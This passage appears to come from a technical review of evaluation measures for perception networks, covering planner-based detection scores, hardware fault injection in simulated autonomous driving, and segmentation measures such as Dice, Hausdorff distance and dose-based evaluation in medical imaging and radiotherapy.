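The main objection to PKL and TIP is that they evaluate a planner as well as a detector. If a planner ignores pedestrians, a detector whose only errors are missing every pedestrian still gets a perfect PKL, because the plan doesn't change. A planner can also be wrong in less obvious ways. The one used in PKL ranked the correct square first only 19 percent of the time, and the position it rated most likely was off by 1.27 metres on average. It also receives no route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether the car should turn left or right.

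The most harmful detection error can differ between two competent planners. Li and Yang simulated a missed stationary obstacle in front of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. One version of the car limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop. Under TIP, a miss at 30 metres was worse for this car than one at 20 or 25 metres, where a collision was inevitable. The other version brakes at up to 6 m/s² and stops in about 20 metres, so it can still avoid an obstacle at 25 metres if the detector finds it.

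TIP's ranking for the first car also depends heavily on how utility is defined. If the car detects an obstacle at 20 metres and brakes evenly, it hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second instead of 14, with a third of the energy. That could save a pedestrian's life, so failing to detect the obstacle at 20 metres can do serious harm.

Li and Yang reply that dependence on the planner is not necessarily a drawback, since the danger of an error depends on how the car reacts. They recommend testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores obtained with the same planner. This is a good answer for a manufacturer that knows which planner its cars will use, but less helpful for a public benchmark, which would need to repeat the ranking with several planners.

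Criticality weights do not need a planner, but they assume constant velocity and depend on limits that someone has to choose. Neural planners learn from realistic scenes, so they may respond unpredictably when a hardware fault flips one bit and produces dozens of false boxes. PKL could therefore be a poor guide to these failures.

### Do perception scores predict driving?

Schreier and colleagues tested how well detection scores predict driving performance. They trained eight kinds of laser-based 3D detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, using the same tracker and the same neural planner, PlanT. The table shows the absolute value of the correlation across the 16 detectors.

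| Measure | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of direction | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

All five measures predicted driving fairly well, but the two based on the planner did worse than ordinary AP at predicting collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, which also rewards completing the route.

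With only 16 detectors, the differences in the table are uncertain. A correlation of 0.85 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, and one of 0.78 has an interval from about 0.47 to 0.92. The intervals should be even wider, because two versions of the same detector are not independent. The planner-based measures were simple distances between planned paths, so the result is only weak evidence about PKL or TIP. The researchers also point out that another planner might give different correlations.

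The results are for detectors with ordinary errors and no hardware faults. AP may be a good predictor of driving performance across these detectors because a better detector usually finds more objects of every kind. A hardware fault, however, can ruin a few frames completely, and AP is a poor measure of such failures.

Studies of complete driving systems give more mixed results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average squared error in a network's steering and other actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality in the CARLA simulator. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of 12 comparisons, while the network with the fewest large relative errors drove best in 10.

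Wang and colleagues compared planners' published scores on two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a four-second path against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where traffic reacts to the car. The table gives rank correlations with the Bench2Drive driving score.

| Recorded-data measure | Planners | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM's combined score | 8 | 0.90 |
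| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |

The last figure should probably be −0.14, based on the seven pairs of scores in the paper, but both values are too weak to be useful with so few planners. The low correlation for avoiding collisions is partly a ceiling effect, since all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the driving score they used counts slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear.

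A driving score is also an imperfect measure of harm. Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.70 for running a red light, so running two red lights multiplies it by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. The safety standard ISO 26262 instead grades severity by injury, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. It combines this grade with how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Grading severity this way in a simulation would require recording at least the impact speed and who was hit.

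### Faults that the car absorbs

DriveFI, the tool that Jha and colleagues built in 2019, carries hardware faults all the way through to a simulated car's movements. They used it with two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They define the safety potential as

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is its stopping distance. If *δ* is zero or less, the car is unsafe. In the simulations, they counted a hazard if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

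The first experiment injected 2,400 random faults into the graphics processor while DriveAV drove on simulated motorways. About 1.9 percent silently changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and 7.35 percent made the software crash or hang. None of the silent errors caused a hazard. The system misclassified some objects for up to eight frames, or about a second, but recovered.

The researchers give three reasons why an error may not cause harm. The system recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error has little time to move the car. Fusion and smoothing suppress sudden changes. At many moments, nothing is close enough for the car to hit.

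With no hazards in 2,400 runs, the chance that a fault causes a hazard could still be up to about 0.12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 10,000 such faults reached the software in a billion hours of driving, they could cause 12 hazards, more than the ten failures that the strictest automotive level allows. The experiment is good evidence that most transient faults are harmless, but it is far too small to show that a car meets the standard.

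### Faults that cause collisions

A fault can defeat these defences if it occurs at the wrong moment or lasts too long. Jha and colleagues searched for such moments by training a probabilistic model of how errors pass from one software module to the next. For each frame, the model estimated whether corrupting one module's output would make *δ* negative. In less than four hours, it selected 561 of the 295,200 combinations of frame and fault in three Apollo scenarios. In simulation, 460 of the 561 caused a hazard.

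The 460 hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 frames, and 95 percent were collisions with a pedestrian. Faults were typically dangerous when the system first registered a pedestrian or had just begun to brake. A tracker can't restore an object it has never recorded. The experiment replaced a module's output with an extreme or wrong value, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle, so it shows what such an error would do but not how often a flipped bit would cause one.

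Jha and colleagues also corrupted the same output for 10 to 100 frames in a row. In one run, the car made up for 30 frames of full throttle by braking afterwards. In another, a fault of the same length came so late that the car could not stop in time.

Faults in stored weights can last much longer. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in CARLA. OpenPilot's main network estimates the lane, the car ahead and the path to follow. The researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights and left them flipped for the rest of the drive. They either chose the bits at random or searched for those that most changed the planned path. The full test of their method had 400 runs, covering four traffic scenarios and five types of fault.

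| Flipped bits | Time of the fault | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Found by search | Random | 21.5% | 59.0% |
| Found by search | Dangerous moment | 24.5% | 61.0% |

Choosing a dangerous moment added only two or three percentage points, whereas in DriveFI the moment was decisive. Timing probably mattered less here because a wrong weight stays in place until a dangerous moment arrives. The random faults also occurred between 20 and 40 seconds into each drive, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. Faults that steered the car right caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, which would leave a human driver very little time to take over.

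The random row understates the danger of ordinary bit flips because the researchers flipped only sign bits there, while the search also covered exponent bits. A fair baseline would flip any of the 32 bits, since the top exponent bit caused nearly all the persistent false objects in YOLOv3. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because common error-correcting memory can't repair them. That memory does detect them, though, so a car could reload the weights.

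A driving system with fewer stages may absorb fewer errors. *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (Huang and Liu, 2023) tested a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The network drove 100 missions in the CARLA simulator, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, while random bits flipped in its inputs, weights and intermediate values. As the flip rate increased, the average error in the commands rose slowly, but the share of missions without a collision and the distance driven changed much more. At low flip rates, the command error was similar in every mission, while the driving results varied widely. The average command error was therefore a poor predictor of failed missions.

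These experiments inject faults in software or at the level of processor instructions. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a more realistic test rig, in which driving software runs on physical hardware connected to a simulation. The rig flips bits in the registers of the main processor and the graphics processor, and the errors pass through the later stages of the driving software.

### Drivable area and segmentation

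Much less evidence links segmentation errors to driving, though DriveFI offers some indirectly. Making lanes or obstacles disappear affected Apollo more than DriveAV, which Jha and colleagues attribute partly to a separate DriveAV network that finds drivable space. If the detector loses a van, this network can still mark the road ahead as blocked. But the two systems drove in different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate that network's benefit.

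An error in the predicted drivable area can matter more when it is farther from the car, even if it covers the same number of pixels. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one row of pixels covers about 7 centimetres of road at 10 metres and 1.1 metres at 40 metres. If a fault moves the far edge of the drivable area by ten rows, the IoU hardly changes at either distance. However, the car misjudges the length of free road by less than a metre when the edge is 10 metres away and by more than 8 metres when it is 40 metres away.

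Two studies from 2020 connect segmentation with simulated driving, though neither injects hardware faults. *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* trains a network to avoid the most dangerous confusions between classes. On one set of street scenes, the best version of this training raised the IoU for pedestrians from 64.6 to 73.4 percent, but mIoU only from 69.6 to 72.8 percent. The researchers also measured the distance driven in the CARLA simulator between collisions and between lane departures, which are better measures of harm than mIoU. But the top speed was 25 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² can stop from that speed in 6 metres, so errors far down the road would rarely matter.

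*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained a network to drive from segmentation maps. The network reached state-of-the-art driving performance with far less effort spent labelling the training images. The paper compared different sets of classes and replaced some detailed outlines with simple boxes. A driving system may therefore tolerate many pixel errors that lower mIoU, as long as the map still shows what the car has to avoid.

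A direct comparison of detection and segmentation would need the same car and routes for both. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) offers a suitable design, although it compares ways of running a detector and doesn't inject faults. Over 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, one program steers and sets the target speed without information about other road users. A separate braking controller responds only to the perception system's output. The experiment measures how often the car fails to brake when it should and how often it brakes hard for no reason. Researchers could use this controller with both kinds of network to compare missed braking, without deciding how many wrong pixels equal one lost box.

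## Choosing measures for medical images

Hospitals use the same kinds of network to judge whether an image shows disease, find lesions and outline tumours. An error can harm a patient if a doctor overlooks a lesion that the network missed, misjudges a treatment because the tumour volume is wrong, or aims radiation at the wrong place. Like the planner-based measures for driving, a useful score has to reflect how errors affect the decisions that follow.

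### Dice and Hausdorff distance

The most common score for medical segmentation is the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count pixels, or voxels in a 3D scan. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both measures rank any two results for the same image in the same order.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two outlines are. For every point on each outline, it takes the distance to the nearest point on the other, then reports the largest of these. *PULSE* (2025), a paper on heart imaging, describes it as the worst-case deviation in millimetres. A single stray pixel can determine the result, so many researchers instead use the 95th percentile of the distances (HD95).

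Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, and the network segments the first perfectly but misses the second. Dice is 20,000 / 20,100, or 0.995, but lesion recall is 50 percent. mIoU also counts pixels rather than objects, so it can stay high when a network misses a pedestrian.

The Hausdorff distance reveals the missed lesion, because it is at least 150 pixels if the lesions are 150 pixels apart. Whether HD95 reveals it depends on the software. The small lesion accounts for one-eleventh (9 percent) of the true outline, so a program that takes the 95th percentile in each direction and reports the larger value gives at least 150 pixels. A program that pools the distances from both directions gives 0, because the missed lesion then contributes only 1 in 21 distances (4.8 percent). Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image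 analysis validation*, warn that different implementations of the same measure can produce substantially different scores.

### An expert consensus

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) developed the main guide to choosing measures, the *Metrics Reloaded* framework, through a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and receive feedback between rounds until they largely agree. The panel began with 30 experts and grew to 73. A core team wrote nine surveys for the other members, and separate groups drafted the recommendations for each task. Another 186 researchers responded to a public survey.

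The panel held a final vote on the framework's ten main parts, each of which needed more than 75 percent agreement. No more than 7 percent of members disagreed with any part. The most disputed topic was calibration, which concerns whether a network's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

A user of the framework first describes the clinical problem in a "problem fingerprint", which records, for example, whether exact boundaries matter, how small the structures are and whether some mistakes are worse than others. The framework uses these answers to assign the problem to one of four categories. If many of the objects are small, it recommends treating the problem as detection, even if the network labels pixels.

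| Example | Category | Main measures for the category |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a skin disease | Image-level classification | A score over all classes, such as balanced accuracy, and one that covers every confidence cutoff |
| Finding multiple sclerosis lesions | Object detection | A rule for matching lesions, then an F score and AP |
| Outlining the liver | Semantic segmentation | Dice or IoU, and a boundary measure |
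| Outlining each surgical instrument | Instance segmentation | Detection measures, then segmentation measures for each matched instrument |

If the experts' own outlines are imprecise, the default boundary measure is surface Dice, the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. For segmentation, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend scoring each image separately and then combining the scores. The Cityscapes benchmark instead pools pixels over the whole test set, which in medicine could let a large tumour in one patient hide a failure in another.

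The framework also includes net benefit, which weighs correct diagnoses against unnecessary interventions:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Here TP and FP are numbers of patients, *N* is the total number of patients and *t* is the probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer has a *t* of 0.1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Network A finds 80 of them and raises 180 false alarms, while network B finds 50 and raises 20 false alarms. Network B has the higher accuracy (93 percent compared with 80 percent), but network A has the higher net benefit (0.060 compared with 0.048).

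The recommendations are based on expert judgement, not on measurements of patient outcomes. Of the experts, 66 percent had a technical background, 24 percent a mixed one and only 7 percent a purely clinical one. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the "best" measures. They say a later step could be to compare patient outcomes, such as survival.

The companion paper by Reinke and colleagues, based on a Delphi process with 62 experts, identifies 37 sources of error in choosing and using measures. In one of its examples, a network that finds only one of three structures has a higher Dice than a network that finds all three. With the two lesions above, a network that finds both but labels only 9,000 of the larger lesion's 10,000 pixels has a Dice of 0.948, while the network that missed one has 0.995.

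Dice also penalises the same boundary error more heavily in small structures. If a network draws a circle with a radius one pixel too small, Dice is 0.98 when the true radius is 50 pixels but 0.78 when it is 5. This helps explain why *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* found Dice below 0.7 for 29.1 percent of structures, more often small ones. A single Dice pass mark for all organs therefore makes little sense.

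Habit still influences the choice of measures. Of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022, about a quarter justified their measures by common practice, and more than half gave no justification (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier‐Hein, 2025, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*).

### Scoring each lesion

Calculating Dice for each lesion and averaging the results gives missed small lesions more weight in the score. In the two-lesion example, the average is 0.5. *Every Component Counts* (2024) tested this approach on three artificial spheres of different sizes. As the smallest sphere disappeared from the prediction, ordinary Dice hardly changed, but the average per sphere fell to 66 percent.

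Real lesions can differ far more in size. *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2026) compares a stroke lesion of 300 millilitres with one of 0.05, a 6,000-fold difference. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) found that Dice for the whole scan correlated only weakly with Dice for individual small lesions, and more strongly with Dice for large ones.

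Lesion scores depend on what counts as finding a lesion. The ISLES'26 stroke competition requires an IoU of at least 0.25 to count a lesion as found. In one example, the best match had an IoU of 0.209, so both the lesion score and the competition's version of Dice were zero, although a doctor might well have noticed the marked area. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) requires an overlap of only one voxel. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) follows rules from a brain tumour competition, which expand every lesion by two voxels and set a minimum size of five voxels. Lesion recall is therefore not directly comparable across the three.

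*Learning to Look Closer* also tested a training method that weights lesions more equally. Lesion recall improved in most groups of patients, but for brain tumours the network also marked more false lesions, and its F1 score fell. Dice alone would have shown little of these changes, since it stayed within its usual variation in every group.

### Volume and position

Doctors use the total volume of tumours on PET scans as a measure of how much cancer a patient has. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) explains why Dice can be a poor guide to this volume. If *P* is the predicted volume and *R* the true one, then

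Dice = 1 − (FP + FN) / (*P* + *R*), while volume error = FP − FN.

False positives and false negatives both lower Dice, but they offset each other in the measured volume. Suppose the true volume is 100 millilitres. A network that misses 20 and wrongly adds 20 has a Dice of 0.80 and exactly the right volume. A network that misses 15 and adds nothing has a Dice of 0.92, but its volume is 15 percent too low.

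In the PET study, Dice was useful for ranking models by their average volume error. For individual patients, its rank correlation with the absolute error in millilitres was only −0.08. A hospital could use Dice to choose a model, but not to decide whether to trust the model's volume estimate for a particular patient.

In radiotherapy, the position of the outline can matter more than detection or volume. Suppose a tumour measures 40 by 40 millimetres on one slice of a scan, and the network draws the right shape 4 millimetres too far to the left. The volume is exact, Dice is 0.90 and the IoU of 0.82 easily counts as a detection. But unless the safety margin covers the error, a 4-millimetre strip of tumour may receive too little radiation and a strip of healthy tissue too much. The Hausdorff distance shows the 4-millimetre error directly.

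*External evaluation of a deep learning-based algorithm* reports a similar contrast in lung radiotherapy. The average tumour volume did not differ significantly between the automatic outlines (11.35 cubic centimetres) and the reference outlines (11.62). However, the dose that at least 98 percent of the outlined tumour would receive was significantly lower, at 50.7 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 53.6. This would fit an outline that is about the right size but partly in the wrong place. The oesophagus showed the opposite pattern, with a volume 23 percent too small but no significant difference in dose.

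Dice also does not account for where the errors are. In *A Novel Distance-Based Metric for Quality Assessment in Image Segmentation*, Rottmayer and Redenbach (2025) added equal numbers of false voxels to artificial 3D images, either along an object's surface or in distant clusters, and the Dice score was the same in both cases.

The location of an error can matter even for a very large structure. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, the bowel region had a volume of about 3 litres and its outline had an average Dice of 0.91, but errors in the position of the region's lower edge correlated strongly with errors in its near-maximum dose.

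### Agreement with clinicians and treatment plans

*The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that outlined the heart for 30 patients with breast cancer. One was a standard model, and the other was trained on scans from the researchers' own hospital. Two radiation oncologists and a medical physicist judged whether they could use each outline unedited, without knowing which model had drawn it.

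| | Standard model | Locally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice | 0.948 | 0.954 |
| Average HD95 | 6.3 mm | 5.1 mm |
| Accepted by first oncologist | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Accepted by second oncologist | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Accepted by physicist | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The raters also judged 17 parts of each outline. The highest reported correlation between these ratings and a geometric measure was 0.48, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. The top and bottom edges of the heart seemed especially important. The physicist accepted the whole outline in 95 percent of the cases where they accepted the bottom edge.

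The results do not rule out a link between Dice and acceptance. With 30 patients, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.15 to 0.72, before any correction for multiple tests. Almost all the Dice scores were close to 0.95, which makes a correlation harder to detect. For two of the three raters, the accepted outlines had a significantly higher average Dice, but only by about 0.01, which is too small a difference to use as a pass mark. The local model may also have learned the hospital's drawing conventions, so some rejected outlines may have been unfamiliar rather than dangerous.

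*Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* (Ni, Chuk and colleagues, 2025) compared six measures with errors in dose in brachytherapy for cervical cancer, which places a radiation source inside the body. The relevant dose is the lowest within the most heavily irradiated 2 cubic centimetres of a nearby organ, so segmentation errors on the far side of the organ hardly matter.

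| Measure | Correlation with dose error |
|---|---|
| Dice | −0.15 |
| Surface Dice | −0.20 |
| HD95 | 0.22 |
| Average distance between outlines | 0.18 |
| Length of outline to redraw | −0.003 |
| Dice weighted towards the tumour | −0.54 |

The weighted version calculates Dice separately in 100 regions and gives more weight to those near the tumour. It had by far the strongest correlation with dose error, but explains only about 29 percent of the variation. The researchers designed it for this treatment, and their analysis combined four organs and four versions of the network. The result needs confirmation on independent patients.

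A measure can be useful for one purpose, such as saving a doctor's time, and poor for another, such as protecting a patient's organs. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* cites studies in which surface Dice and the length of outline to redraw were better than volume-based measures such as Dice at predicting editing time and acceptability. In Ni and colleagues' study, surface Dice and the length to redraw were almost useless for predicting dose error.

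Correlations also vary between organs. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reports a correlation of −0.795 between HD95 and dose difference for the mouth, and interprets this to mean that worse outlines had smaller dose differences. But the manual outlines gave lower doses than the automatic ones. If the researchers subtracted the automatic dose from the manual one, the differences would be negative, and the correlation would mean that worse outlines had larger dose errors, as one would expect.

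Two reviews suggest that the problem is widespread. According to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), an analysis of a competition on head and neck scans found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and compliance with dose requirements. *From Vision to Context* (2026) covers 13 studies of networks that use prompts to outline radiotherapy targets. All 13 reported Dice, but none assessed the effect on dose. Dose is itself a substitute for outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival and side effects.

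### Measuring faults in medical networks

The same choices affect fault-injection experiments. Suppose a network correctly segments a slice of 512 × 512 pixels, each 1 millimetre wide, until a flipped bit changes its output. In one case, the fault erases the 100-pixel lesion but leaves the larger one. In the other, it shifts the outline of the 40-millimetre tumour by 4 millimetres. The table shows the results under the two rules for critical faults from the street-scene tests, along with lesion recall and the Hausdorff distance.

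| Measure | Small lesion erased | Outline shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that change class | 0.04%, tolerable | 0.12%, tolerable |
| Drop in mIoU | 0.5 points, accepted | 9.2 points, warning |
| Lesion recall | 50% | 100% |
| Hausdorff distance | at least 150 mm | 4 mm |

Neither rule classifies either fault as critical, although both faults could harm a patient. For a network that finds lesions, researchers could instead count the lesions that a fault adds to or removes from the fault-free output. For radiotherapy, they could plan the treatment from the faulty outline and calculate the dose that the tumour and nearby organs would receive.
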